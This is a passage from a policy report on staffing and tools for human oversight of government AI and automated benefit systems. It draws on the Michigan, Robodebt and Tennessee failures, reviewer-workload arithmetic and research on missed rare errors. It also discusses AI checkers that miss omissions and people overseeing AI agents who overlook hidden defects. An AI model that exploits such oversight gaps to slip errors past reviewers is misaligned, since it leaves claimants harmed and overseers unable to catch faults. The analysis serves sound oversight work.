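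Trained models also make legal review before launch harder. A lawyer can read the instruction to divide annual income by 26 and compare it with the law, but cannot read a trained model that way. The lawyer can still examine what the agency does with the model's output, including its deadlines, payment holds and letters.

One advantage of LLMs over these older systems is that they can read explanations that do not fit a form. One mother wrote in the margin of a TennCare questionnaire that her son belonged to a disability programme, because none of the questions let her report it. An LLM could look for such notes and send those cases to a caseworker. It would miss some, so the agency would need to test how many.

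### Would more reviewers have prevented the failures?

The three cases had different mixtures of causes:

| Possible cause | Michigan | Australia | Tennessee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money and staff | An agency in debt automated as much as it could | Officers could investigate only a small share of the cases the government wanted to pursue | Employees had to make up for missing data by hand |
| Missing authority | Examiners applied the same rules as the software | Officers had no meaningful part in calculating debts | Call-centre workers could not decide eligibility |
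| Contract terms | Minor, since the agency controlled the rules | Little apparent role, since the department developed the scheme | Minor, since a state official controlled the design |
| Legal error | The agency gave inadequate notice and inferred intent from silence | Income averaging was unlawful | TennCare sent misleading notices and denied hearings |

Contracts explain less of what went wrong in Michigan and Tennessee than in Indiana's dispute with IBM over its welfare system. Michigan's consultant recommended human review, and the agency rejected it. In Tennessee, the state official decided which changes to TEDS came first, and because she considered others more urgent, TennCare kept the 95-page citation in its notices for more than three years after finalising its rules. In either state, a vendor could have met its contract while the agency continued to break the law.

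Michigan provides the best evidence that more reviewers would have helped, since investigators' findings were wrong about half as often as the computer's. At the investigators' error rate, the computer-only cases would have produced about 17,700 wrong findings instead of 34,200. This estimate is rough because the cases the agency referred to investigators may have differed from the rest. Even with an investigator involved, 44% of findings were wrong. Hiring more people to apply the same logic trees would still have left thousands of innocent people with fraud penalties, so the agency also had to stop treating people's silence as intent to commit fraud.

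In Australia, more reviewers would have helped only if they had obtained people's real earnings. Officers who only checked the arithmetic would still have approved unlawful debts. BTW Media reports that later versions of the scheme involved more staff, yet the Federal Court still found it unlawful. Even the older process allowed averaging income as a last resort, so a careful officer following the guidelines could have made the same legal error.

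Proper investigations would also have made the scheme far smaller. At the old rate of 20,000 cases a year, 783,000 assessments would have taken about 39 years, or roughly 39 times as many officers to finish in one year. The planned scale was possible only without the investigations that made the debts reliable. US federal agencies that have cut staff may be similarly tempted to drop such checks.

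A lawyer with the power to stop the launch of Robodebt could have prevented more harm than thousands of extra reviewers. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that ministers receive, with each proposal, any legal advice on whether it needs new legislation. It also recommended that agencies consult frontline staff during design and publish business rules so that outside experts can examine them.

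In Tennessee, extra employees might have found more of the missing disability records, but only if they knew where to look. In 2023, an employee put a man with disabilities in the wrong category because the usual place in TEDS did not show that he qualified. The official in charge said the employee should have checked elsewhere. More lawyers would not have solved the problem with appeals, because they would have applied the same policy for closing them.

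TennCare could excuse a missed appeal deadline, but it deliberately left this exception out of its termination notices, so many people who could have used it had no reason to ask. Between April and December 2023, TennCare's lawyers accepted about 95% of the requests they received.

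## Why do agencies lack the staff and tools?

Will reported that Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the Department of Agriculture (USDA), called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" at a Washington conference in October 2026. Rojas said that after cutbacks, USDA had neither the resources nor the contract support for it. He wants AI tools to do the work and report back. Another federal official at the conference took a different position on keeping a human in the loop.

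Rojas wanted limits on AI agents, including minimal privileges and continuous monitoring. He also wanted a good risk management framework, an analysis of the agency's networks, and a buffer zone between its internal systems and the outside world. He expected vendors to improve how they build AI into their products, and favoured more regulation of AI companies.

Ajay Phogat, the adviser at US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), supported keeping humans in the loop because of the threat AI poses to security. He warned that defences that agencies had considered extremely secure were becoming meaningless. This is a good reason for human oversight, but it does not address Rojas's point that agencies have too few people to do it.

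Rojas is right that reviewers can't protect anyone if they have no time to review. But his plan would replace some of their work with technical work, because staff would have to set the agents' permissions, read the monitoring alerts and act on them. Network monitoring can show that an agent opened a database it had no reason to open, but not that it misread a payslip and drafted a wrongful refusal. Both men work in IT, and Rojas's approach suits sorting security alerts better than deciding claims. OMB's M-25-21 requires human oversight of high-impact uses, even at an agency that has lost staff.

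### Staff losses since 2025

The two officials also work for departments with very different staffing. GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) reports that all 22 large agencies it covers had fewer employees in January 2026 than in December 2024. About 378,000 people left and 127,000 joined, for a net loss of about 11%.

| Agency | December 2024 | January 2026 | Change | Hires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
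| Agriculture | 91,047 | 74,956 | -17.7% | 6,203 |
| Homeland Security (includes CBP) | 231,337 | 229,342 | -0.9% | 25,728 |
| Treasury (includes the tax service) | 117,063 | 86,461 | -26.1% | 3,939 |
| Veterans Affairs | 480,075 | 445,256 | -7.3% | 28,732 |
| Social Security Administration | 57,952 | 49,988 | -13.7% | 91 |
| General Services Administration | 13,391 | 8,467 | -36.8% | 232 |
| Office of Personnel Management | 3,037 | 2,006 | -33.9% | 195 |

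The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the civil service, reports in *The Federal Workforce One Year into the Trump Administration* that U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) added staff. The hiring freeze that began in January 2025 exempted jobs in immigration enforcement, national security and public safety.

Agencies have not recovered since. OPM's *Workforce Changes* puts the net loss since 20 January 2025 at 258,108 employees as of September 2026, although some defence data are incomplete. About 141,000 people left through the deferred resignation program, which paid employees for several months if they agreed to resign. Agencies replaced 20,600 of them, according to an analysis reported in *Agencies backfilled 20,600 employees who left government under the deferred resignation programs* (Newhouse, 2026). OPM disputed the findings but pointed out that, by the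 same analysis, about 85% of those who left had not been replaced.

Over roughly the same period, the number of AI uses in agencies' inventories doubled. But the total number of employees is only a rough guide to how much oversight agencies can do, because three groups of staff do different parts of the work and cannot easily replace one another.

### Caseworkers who review

Federal job statistics have no category for people who review AI outputs, so they can't show how large this shortage is, but they cover the occupations that reviewers are likely to come from. The Partnership for Public Service found that the number of revenue officers, tax specialists and tax examiners fell by nearly a third between September 2024 and January 2026. The government also lost 9,249 contact representatives in 2025, before subtracting new hires. These employees help the public with questions about benefits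 and taxes.

Losing contact representatives could weaken review even if the number of caseworkers stayed the same. A claimant may mention a fact on the phone that the system never received, and the Allegheny County study suggests that such facts help people notice wrong scores. With fewer people answering the phones, a caseworker is more likely to have only the data the system used.

Review also competes with ordinary work for staff time. A Brookings Institution analysis concluded that staff cuts and instability at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) led to slower processing and worse phone service in the 2026 tax season, according to a summary in Protect Democracy's *The Civil Service Archive*. A manager with a growing backlog has a strong reason to shorten each review, and the public will notice the backlog long before it notices worse reviews.

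The Social Security Administration hired 91 people while 8,146 left, and the effects of hiring so few will take longer to appear. New caseworkers learn to recognise doubtful claims partly by handling cases beside experienced colleagues. An agency that hires almost nobody for a year will later have fewer people with that experience, just as it asks them to check more AI outputs.

### Technical staff who test and monitor

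Technical staff design tests, investigate unexpected results and check whether a system has become less accurate. An experienced caseworker usually cannot do this work, and a data scientist usually cannot judge a disability claim.

The Biden administration brought at least 200 experts into government through its AI Talent Surge, according to Langevin. Many were still in their probationary period in 2025 and so had fewer job protections. GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2026) found that many agencies reduced their probationary staff after January 2025 in response to presidential directives. Langevin also reports deep cuts to digital teams, including the AI Corps at DHS and 18F, a technology group within the General Services Administration (GSA). She writes that it is now difficult to tell where the government's remaining AI specialists work.

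The Department of Defense has the clearest example of an understaffed oversight office. As of February 2026, the office responsible for its Responsible AI program had filled three of its ten authorised posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The department counted 378 AI uses that month, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026). The military services and defence agencies carry out most of the program, so the three employees did not have to oversee every use themselves. But those organisations depended on the central office for guidance and coordination.

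The Defense Department's Responsible AI council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials blamed other priorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post on GAO's findings. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that collaboration would have helped solve problems they had during the gap. The Air Force, for example, struggled to learn how others handled the work while it was building its own governance structure.

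Some of this shortage predates the cuts. GAO had earlier recommended that the department assign responsibility for defining and identifying its AI workforce, and the department still has not fully carried out that recommendation. Until it does, it can count vacancies in one office but cannot reliably determine how many AI specialists it has or needs.

### Contracting staff who write and enforce terms

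When an agency procures an AI system, its contracting staff decide much of what the other two groups can do. For example, a data scientist who needs the system's logs depends on a contract that entitles the agency to them, and on someone objecting if the vendor does not deliver them.

Tillipman and Schooner, who study government procurement, describe the federal acquisition workforce as smaller, more junior and in many respects less experienced than it was a generation ago. That workforce awarded about $755 billion in contracts in the 2024 fiscal year. Some contracting offices have also lost many staff to recent layoffs. The National Institutes of Health formally laid off 807 people in 2025, 340 of whom worked in contracting or program management, according to APS News (2026).

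GSA had to absorb more purchasing as it lost staff. GAO notes in its audit of AI acquisitions that presidential orders in March and April 2025 directed agencies to consolidate purchasing at GSA. By January 2026, GSA had lost more than a third of its employees. Its procurement arm now aims to hire 1,000 people, mainly for entry-level jobs (Robles, 2026, *GSA procurement shop aims to hire 1,000 employees with an entry-level emphasis*). This may rebuild the workforce over several years, but a new recruit is unlikely to know which rights an agency needs when a vendor replaces its underlying model.

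Even experienced contracting officers need technical advice. According to GovWin's *Federal AI Investments in the FY 2027 Budget Request*, officials told GAO that a shortage of data scientists and software engineers made it harder to define requirements, understand risks, set performance measures and evaluate vendors' proposals. This shortage also causes oversight problems after the purchase. If nobody can say what error rate is acceptable, the contract will not set one, and the agency will have little basis for demanding a correction.

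Agencies could save work by reusing contract terms that worked well for other buyers. GAO found that GSA, DHS and the Departments of Defense and Veterans Affairs did not systematically collect lessons from their AI purchases, including lessons about data rights and testing. Officials at all four said their policies did not require it. The agencies agreed to change those policies. Until they do, a contracting officer may spend weeks negotiating a clause that a colleague elsewhere has already worked out.

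### Why agencies struggle to replace people

Hiring takes months even when an agency has permission and money. GAO took an average of 105.4 days to hire IT managers in fiscal 2024, against OPM's goal of 94.6, according to a report by GAO's inspector general described in *IT hiring at GAO lags watchdog’s own timeframes, OIG finds* (Bracken, 2026). GAO attributed the delay partly to interview panels and occasional multiple rounds of interviews. The inspector general warned that good candidates might accept other jobs while they waited. Cutting these interviews, however, could make it harder for an agency to recognise real expertise.

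Retirements have since hit GAO's IT division particularly hard, its acting head told Congress in March 2026. GAO's auditors find many of the capacity problems in other agencies, so these retirements could make those problems harder to detect.

Pay is another obstacle. The main federal pay scale stops below $200,000 a year, while large AI companies pay experienced engineers several times as much. An agency may still attract people who care about its mission or want a stable job, but the layoffs of 2025 made federal jobs seem less secure.

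The government's main new effort to recruit technologists is the US Tech Force, which hires people early in their careers for two-year terms. It could quickly supply people who can build tests and read logs. Langevin thinks the focus on early-career staff is too narrow, because agencies also need product managers, privacy experts and procurement specialists who can turn technical findings into decisions. The short terms are also a problem, because if a system stays in use for six years, three successive recruits might have to learn its faults, and none of them would have been there when the agency bought it.

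OPM itself has lost much of its expertise. Its workforce shrank by 35% between the end of 2024 and March 2026, according to HR Dive. Of those who left, 57% had at least 11 years of federal service, MeriTalk reported, and OPM also lost 41% of its employees under 30. It had still not carried out a GAO recommendation from February 2023 to plan how to close its skills gaps. OPM officials said they had prioritized workforce changes in line with the agency's new strategic plan.

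### What the missing tools prevent

Even a well-staffed team needs access to the system it oversees. There appears to be no public count of how many agencies lack each of the following tools, so the evidence for this shortage is weaker than for the shortage of staff. It is easier to establish how lacking each tool interferes with oversight.

**Model weights and training data.** A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds to an input. Many vendors withhold them and offer the model only as an online service. An agency without the weights cannot store its own copy of the model, so it may be unable to rerun a disputed decision on the version that produced it. Without the training data, the agency cannot check whether the model learned from unreliable records, such as Michigan's old fraud findings.

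Access to an LLM's weights has limits, because even specialists often cannot explain its answers by examining them. An agency can also choose a model it can download and run itself. It could then keep an old version for as long as it liked, but it would need technical staff to operate and secure the model.

**Complete logs.** An agency needs logs to find out how an error happened or, as in Michigan, whether a person or the computer made a decision. Suppose the invented benefits agency's vendor keeps only the final fraud score. When a claimant appeals, the agency cannot tell whether the system used the wrong earnings or produced a bad score from correct ones. If the vendor deletes its records after 30 days and claimants have 60 days to appeal, the records may be gone before an appeal is filed.

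An agency needs a test set of its own past cases because a vendor's accuracy figure may come from another agency with different claimants and rules. The cases need established outcomes, and the set must include enough unusual cases to measure the system's errors on them. The agency should also keep part of the set secret so that the vendor can't adjust the product to do well on those particular cases.

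Without such a set, the agency cannot run a meaningful acceptance test. It can only confirm that the software starts, returns a score and connects to its records.

**Monitoring across vendors.** Some faults arise when one company's product passes data to another's. The benefits agency might buy its case software, fraud score and LLM from three vendors. Suppose the case software starts to record seasonal work with a new code, which the fraud system reads as missing income. The fraud system then flags more farm workers, but each vendor's dashboard shows its own product running normally. The fault in Allegheny County also arose in the supply of data. An oversight team can trace this kind of error only if it can follow a case through all the products.

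**Control over updates.** If the benefits agency tests the LLM in January and the vendor replaces it in March, the agency no longer knows how often the summaries omit important facts. If refusals then rise in April, the oversight team cannot easily tell whether the new model or a change in the claims caused the increase. Running the same test set on both versions would help the team find out, but the vendor would have to announce the update and keep the old version available for a while.

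Buying more software would fill only some of these gaps. Building a test set takes caseworkers away from current claims, logs are useful only if technical staff can interpret them, and an agency may get notice of an update only if someone negotiated for that notice. So an agency that hires more reviewers but no other staff may see little improvement in its system-level oversight.

### Small agencies, states and local governments

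Some oversight work takes a small agency almost as much effort as it takes a large one. Suppose that about 10% of a system's decisions are wrong and an agency wants to estimate that rate to within three percentage points, with 95% confidence. An agency that makes 400,000 decisions a year must recheck a random sample of about 385, or 0.1%, while a county that makes 2,000 must recheck about 320, or 16%. The county also needs somebody who can design the sample, and it may not have a data scientist.

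In a March 2026 analysis, Langevin gives the example of the federal Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, which supervises people on probation and parole in Washington. She found that it was still developing its procedures for AI governance and waivers, while DHS already had central review structures. The agency is smaller than DHS, but its decisions can affect people's liberty. Langevin also notes that some chief AI officers have dedicated staff, while others combine the role with unrelated duties.

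Small agencies may need less oversight capacity now. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that federal AI use is concentrated in a handful of large agencies. But a small agency with its first high-impact system needs most of the same skills as a large agency that already has many.

States and local governments face the same fixed costs, and M-25-21 does not require them to keep an inventory or test their systems. A county that buys a standard product is a small customer, so the vendor has little reason to change the product's logs or delay an update for it. The county's main advantage is that managers and caseworkers may work in the same building, so a caseworker who notices a strange pattern can tell the person in charge that day.

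The United Kingdom had a similar skills problem without comparable job cuts. In *Use of AI in Government* (2025), the Public Accounts Committee, which examines public spending for Parliament, reported that about half of the roles advertised in civil service digital and data campaigns in 2024 went unfilled. In an earlier National Audit Office survey, 70% of the government bodies that responded considered a lack of skills a barrier to adopting AI. The British figures cover digital jobs in general, not oversight staff specifically, but they suggest that reversing the American cuts would not be enough to fill the technical posts.

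### Could AI free enough time for review?

Supporters of faster adoption can reply that AI will ease the shortage by doing routine work and leaving people more time to check difficult cases. This is plausible for caseworkers. If an LLM drafts a letter in seconds, the caseworker who would have written it can spend that time reading the claimant's file.

One of the few public estimates of time saved by AI comes from the State Department. Will reported that Gray Barrett, who helps the department's employees use AI, estimated that its chatbot, StateChat, saves people about two hours a week on average. If all 27,403 employees who remained in January 2026 saved that much, the total would equal about 1,370 full-time jobs. The department had lost 4,245 employees since December 2024, so even under this generous assumption, the time saved would make up for only about a third of the lost staff and leave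 none for additional review.

Time saved in one job does not necessarily help in another. Saving a diplomat two hours does not give the department an engineer who can test a visa system. There is also no estimate of how StateChat's users spend the hours they save. They might check the chatbot's work more carefully, write more documents or leave work on time.

The older cases provide better evidence of what agencies do with the capacity they gain. Once Robodebt took over the calculations, the Australian department pursued far more cases, though it could have kept the number the same and let officers investigate each one more thoroughly. Michigan's unemployment agency likewise rejected its consultant's advice to have examiners review the computer's fraud findings.

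New AI tools also create work for the people who support them. At the October conference, the Library of Congress's director of digital strategy said the library often receives more proposals for AI experiments than it can support because so many employees want to take part. The library has created an "AI ops" role for the operational work these projects need, and staffing it uses up part of the time the tools save.

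An agency can still use saved time for review if it decides to do so early. The benefits agency could measure how long caseworkers take before and after it introduces the LLM, then reserve a fixed share of the time saved for reading original files. It would have to do this before setting its next budget, because hours that managers have already counted as job cuts are no longer available for review.

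## How many reviewers does an agency need?

An agency can estimate how many reviewers it needs before it buys a system:

Reviewers = flagged cases × hours per case ÷ productive hours per person per year

Productive hours are the hours left for casework after leave, sickness and meetings. The invented benefits agency receives 400,000 claims a year. Suppose that 2% are fraudulent, and that the system catches 80% of the fraud but also wrongly flags 8% of honest claims. These figures are invented too. They produce the following workload:

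1. Of the 8,000 fraudulent claims, the system flags 6,400.
2. Of the 392,000 honest claims, it flags 31,360.
3. Caseworkers therefore receive 37,760 flags, and about 17% of them are right.
4. At 30 minutes per flag, the reviews take 18,880 hours. With 1,500 productive hours per person, the agency needs 12.6 full-time reviewers.

At three minutes per flag, the same formula gives 1.3 reviewers. The formula doesn't measure whether three minutes is long enough to find a mistake, so the agency has to set the review time first, by timing caseworkers who read the whole file.

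Most flags are wrong because honest claimants outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to one. If caseworkers clear 70% of the wrong flags, 9,408 honest claimants still face an adverse decision. Even if caseworkers refuse every fraudulent claim they see, about 60% of the people they refuse are honest. To cut that share to 5%, they would have to clear about 99% of the wrong flags. Hiring more caseworkers with the same error rate would not lower the share.

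### What changes the result

The next table changes one part of the example at a time. It keeps the 30-minute review and assumes that caseworkers always clear 70% of wrong flags.

| Setting | Flags | Flags that are right | Reviewers | Honest claimants refused | Fraudulent claims not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 37,760 | 17% | 12.6 | 9,408 | 1,600 |
| Higher threshold (catches 60% of fraud, flags 3% of honest claims) | 16,560 | 29% | 5.5 | 3,528 | 3,200 |
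| Lower threshold (catches 90%, flags 15%) | 66,000 | 11% | 22.0 | 17,640 | 800 |
| Better system (catches 80%, flags 4%) | 22,080 | 29% | 7.4 | 4,704 | 1,600 |
| Fraud half as common (1% of claims) | 34,880 | 9% | 11.6 | 9,504 | 800 |

Lowering the threshold finds 800 more fraudulent claims but adds 28,240 flags. Reviewers spend almost 18 hours for each additional fraud found, compared with an average of about three hours in the original example. A manager who sees only the average could easily approve the lower threshold.

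If fraud is half as common, the agency will find half as much of it but need almost as many reviewers. A vendor's results from an agency with more fraud will therefore overstate how productive the system will be at this one. Doubling the review time to an hour doubles the number of reviewers to 25.2.

### How long real reviews take

Some of the shortest reviews are in SNAP, the US food assistance program. Under a 2025 law, states with payment error rates of 6% or more must pay part of the cost of benefits from October 2027, so states want to catch mistakes before benefits go out. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) cites one state where experienced caseworkers checked income in under five minutes per case and did broader checks in about seven and a half. At those speeds, the benefits agency would need two or three reviewers. But the SNAP staff looked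 for mistakes in a few parts of a case, which takes less time than deciding whether somebody committed fraud.

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a much more labour-intensive programme, in which staff re-examine existing claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (DWP, 2025) gives a target of 5,930 full-time reviewers by March 2025 and reports 923,630 reviews in the year to then. The programme was still growing, and DWP recruited 2,500 of the staff between July 2024 and February 2025 (DWP, 2025). If there were about 4,500 reviewers on average over the year, each completed roughly 205 reviews. If each worked 1,500 productive hours that year, a review took about seven hours, including the time new staff spent learning the job. At that pace, the benefits agency would need about 184 reviewers.

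These reviews are expensive. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) puts the programme's dedicated funding at £447 million over three years, which is about £390 for each of its 1.15 million reviews. The same office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* reports that the programme had saved an estimated £581 million by March 2025. But the share of reviewed claims with a mistake fell from 32% in the first year to 20% in the third, which was lower than DWP had expected. An agency that plans its staffing from a small pilot may also overestimate how many mistakes its reviewers will find.

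### What the simple estimate leaves out

The figure of 12.6 covers only the first review of each flag. The agency also has to handle appeals, train people, watch the system and cope with busy months. Under some further invented assumptions, the total rises to 30:

| Work | Assumption | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| First reviews | 37,760 flags, 30 minutes each | 12.6 |
| Second reviews | All 15,808 refusals, 30 minutes each | 5.3 |
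| Appeals | 15% of the refusals that remain, three hours each | 3.3 |
| Checks of unflagged claims | 299 a month, 30 minutes each | 1.2 |
| Test files with known answers | One for every 20 flags, 30 minutes each | 0.6 |
| Training | 100 hours a year for each person above | 1.5 |
| Spare capacity for peaks | 20% of first reviews | 2.5 |
| Monitoring | Staff for data, testing and the vendor | 3.0 |
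| **Total** | | **30.0** |

At $40 an hour, the labour cost Chohlas-Wood assumes for SNAP reviewers, the annual cost rises from about $755,000 to $1.8 million. Technical staff would probably cost more.

The table assumes that second reviewers reverse half of the wrong refusals, not 70%, because they read the same files as the first reviewers and will tend to make some of the same mistakes. At that rate, 4,704 honest claimants would still not get their benefit.

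Spare capacity matters because the system holds a claimant's payment until a caseworker acts. Suppose flags rise to 50% above average for one month. A team of 12.6 would end the month with almost 1,600 unreviewed holds. If flags then returned to the average, the team would have no spare time to reduce the backlog. With 20% more capacity, the team would end the month with about 940 unreviewed holds and clear them within two months.

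A team that falls behind may also do less for each person. DWP's jobcentres had 2,100 fewer work coaches than they needed in the first half of 2024–25. According to the National Audit Office's *Work coach shortage leads DWP to reduce support for Universal Credit claimants*, 57% of jobcentres cut back support when caseloads were too high.

### Why people miss rare errors

People are worse at finding things that rarely appear. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and co-authors had people search images in an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

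Experts also miss problems that rarely occur. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) studied specialists who read mammograms, the X-ray images used to find breast cancer. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal work, where cancer is rare. The specialists missed 30% of the cancers, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, so the researchers could compare error rates when cancer was rare and when it was common.

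People may miss rare targets because they stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing, or because they get so used to answering "absent" that they respond too fast. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attributed most misses to drifting attention. The remedy depends on the cause, since an "undo" button might help someone who clicked too fast but not someone who never noticed the problem.

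These percentages do not transfer directly to case files, because a caseworker reads documents for minutes instead of scanning an image for seconds, and can phone the claimant. But people also miss many errors in text. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that in an experiment by Biro and colleagues, doctors reviewing AI-drafted patient messages caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted mistakes.

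The effect also depends on what is rare in each queue. In the fraud queue, 83% of flags are wrong, so fraud is relatively rare, and caseworkers who get used to clearing flags might let too much of it through. Serious omissions in the LLM's summaries are closer to what the experiments tested. If 1% of the 37,760 summaries leave out an important fact, there are 378 such omissions a year. Caseworkers would miss 26 of them at a 7% miss rate and 113 at a 30% miss rate.

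So a vendor that improves its product can make the remaining errors harder to catch. The improvement is usually still worth having. In Wolfe's task, targets became 50 times rarer while the miss rate roughly quadrupled, so people missed far fewer of them in total. But an agency would be wrong to assume that its reviewers still catch the same share of errors.

A second reviewer may not catch the errors that the first one misses. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed experiments in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51% of them, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. If most people make the same mistake, adding voters makes the wrong answer more likely to win. An agency should therefore let either of two reviewers stop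 a refusal, instead of requiring both to agree that it is wrong.

### Testing reviewers with inserted cases

Airports use threat image projection to keep rare threats in screeners' minds. The system adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag and afterwards notifies the screener that the threat was artificial. Many countries require it, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). Supervisors also use the results to find screeners who need more training.

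Evidence suggests that such tests can improve detection as well as measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a letter that appeared in 10% of images. They found more of the real targets when the researchers mixed in 50 test images that contained the letter and gave feedback on them. The main reason seems to be that the tests made targets feel more common. But when there were two kinds of target, detection improved mostly for the kind that appeared often in the tests.

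Inserting cases has other limits. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven remedies Wolfe's group tried, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. Epping and colleagues found the same trade-off in a field experiment with 290 people on a medical image platform. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that, in a simulation, inserting cases did no better than having two people read each image.

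The extra alertness may also fade quickly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people overseeing AI agents resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after the agent had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but they are a reason to spread test files through the year rather than run one annual exercise.

If the benefits agency adds one test file for every 20 flags, it will have about 157 a month, enough to estimate the whole team's monthly detection rate to within about eight percentage points. An individual caseworker would need roughly a year to see that many, so managers should not judge anyone on one month's results. The files should include omitted letters and outdated addresses as well as obvious fraud, since practice with one kind of error may not help with another. The case software must prevent test files from triggering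 real letters or payments.

### What sampling can do

Test files measure the reviewers' performance, but the agency also needs to find errors in claims that no reviewer sees. Suppose 1% of the claims that the system passes are wrong. The chance that a random sample of *n* claims contains no errors is then 0.99ⁿ. For 299 claims, this is just below 5%, so the sample has about a 95% chance of containing at least one error.

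The number of claims staff need to check depends on how rare the errors are, and again hardly at all on the agency's size. In the running example, the system passes 362,240 claims, of which 1,600 (0.44%) are fraudulent. A sample of 299 has a 73% chance of including at least one fraudulent claim, and raising that chance to 95% takes 677 claims. The sample must also be larger if staff miss some of the errors in it. If they spot 70% of errors, the agency needs 427 claims instead of 299 for a 95% chance of finding at least one error when the error rate is 1%.

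One error in 299 claims is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 1.9%. To measure the rate more precisely, the agency would need a larger sample or several months of results.

Checking every passed claim would be far more expensive. It would take about 121 full-time reviewers, who would spend 113 hours for each fraudulent claim they found. At $40 an hour, that is worthwhile only if a missed fraud costs the agency more than about $4,500. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) uses similar logic in a test of an AI reviewer. It estimates that a full check takes 27 minutes and an undetected error wastes ten hours, so checking everything saves time only when the error rate exceeds 4.5%. By this reasoning, reviewing the fraud flags is easily worthwhile, because most of them are wrong and a wrong refusal can do serious harm.

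Sampling can reveal a faulty system, but it does not protect an individual claimant. If the agency rechecked 299 of its 15,808 refusals, it would expect to find about 178 honest claimants, which should be more than enough to make it suspend the flagging. But the other 9,230 honest claimants would still be without their benefit. To help them, the agency would have to reopen the cases it did not sample, so it should decide before sampling what result would lead it to reopen them.

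DWP samples its benefit payments to measure errors. In 2025–26, its samples covered benefits that made up 91% of its benefit spending, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026). DWP estimated that it overpaid 6.0% of spending outside the state pension. Measuring the errors has not been enough to fix them, and 2025–26 was the 38th year in which auditors qualified the department's accounts because of fraud and error.

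### How to stretch scarce staff

**Risk tiers** let an agency spend more review time on some cases than on others. For SNAP, Code for America's *Reducing Payment Error Rates for SNAP* calls it unrealistic to review every case and recommends concentrating on those most prone to error. U.S. Digital Response's *Is This Working?* advises states to look first for the mistakes that change a payment most. But a sum that is small to a benefits agency may matter to a claimant, so the agency should not use tiers to shorten the review before refusing benefits.

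The agency could instead use a short first look to clear people. A caseworker would spend five minutes looking for an obvious innocent explanation, such as seasonal work, and give the file a full 30-minute review if they found none. If this cleared half of the wrong flags, the agency would need about 9.5 first reviewers rather than 12.6. The short look would also clear some fraudulent claims.

**Fewer flags** save more time. The agency could raise the threshold until its current reviewers can handle the flags. It could also choose a system that is better at identifying doubtful cases. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. An agency that compares only accuracy could end up with a third more review work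 than necessary.

**AI-assisted checking** could shorten each review. Chohlas-Wood used federal records to simulate SNAP checks in 27 jurisdictions where payment errors were 6% or higher. One approach used a statistical model to rank cases by risk, and another used an LLM to point reviewers to specific discrepancies, such as a wage that did not match a pay stub. Using both brought 26 jurisdictions below 6%, compared with 25 for risk scores alone and 19 for the LLM alone. Where both the combination and risk scores alone succeeded, risk scores alone typically took about seven times as much review time.

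The simulation shows how much a good tool could save, but not whether such a tool exists. Chohlas-Wood assumed that 80% of the AI's flags would be right. At that rate, the benefits agency would have only 8,000 fraud flags to review and would need 2.7 people. But because fraud is so rare, to reach 80% the system could wrongly flag no more than 0.4% of honest claims, a twentieth of the rate in the example. The AI also cannot find unreported income if nothing in the file points to it.

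Using one AI to check another is risky when both make the same mistakes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found that AI judges tend to overlook facts missing from AI-written medical notes, and none of the five kinds of remedy it tested made them reliable enough to use. Suppose the benefits agency adds a second LLM to check its summaries. About 76 of the 378 omissions would remain if the checker caught 80% of them, but all 378 would remain if it missed the same facts as the first system. In that case, automation bias may also make caseworkers trust the summaries more because a second system has approved them. The agency should test the checker on real errors from the first system before reducing human review.

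**Not deploying the system** may be the best choice for an agency that has recently lost staff. Suppose the benefits agency can spare only four caseworkers for first reviews, enough to review 12,000 flags a year properly. At the original threshold, they would have less than ten minutes for each flag. Even the higher threshold in the table produces 16,560 flags, so the agency would have to raise it further. If, at a threshold four people can handle, the system finds no more fraud than the agency's older checks or leads to more wrongful refusals, the agency should leave it switched off.

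## What do government AI contracts already say about human oversight?

Even with enough reviewers, an agency cannot oversee an AI system if its contract gives them no records to check and no way to stop the system. The most detailed US contract language on these points is clause 552.239-7001, which the General Services Administration (GSA) drafted in March 2026, revised in June and put into effect on 19 October. It requires vendors to supply, among other things, summaries of the system's steps and access for testing, but leaves agencies to decide when an employee must examine a decision.

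### The March draft

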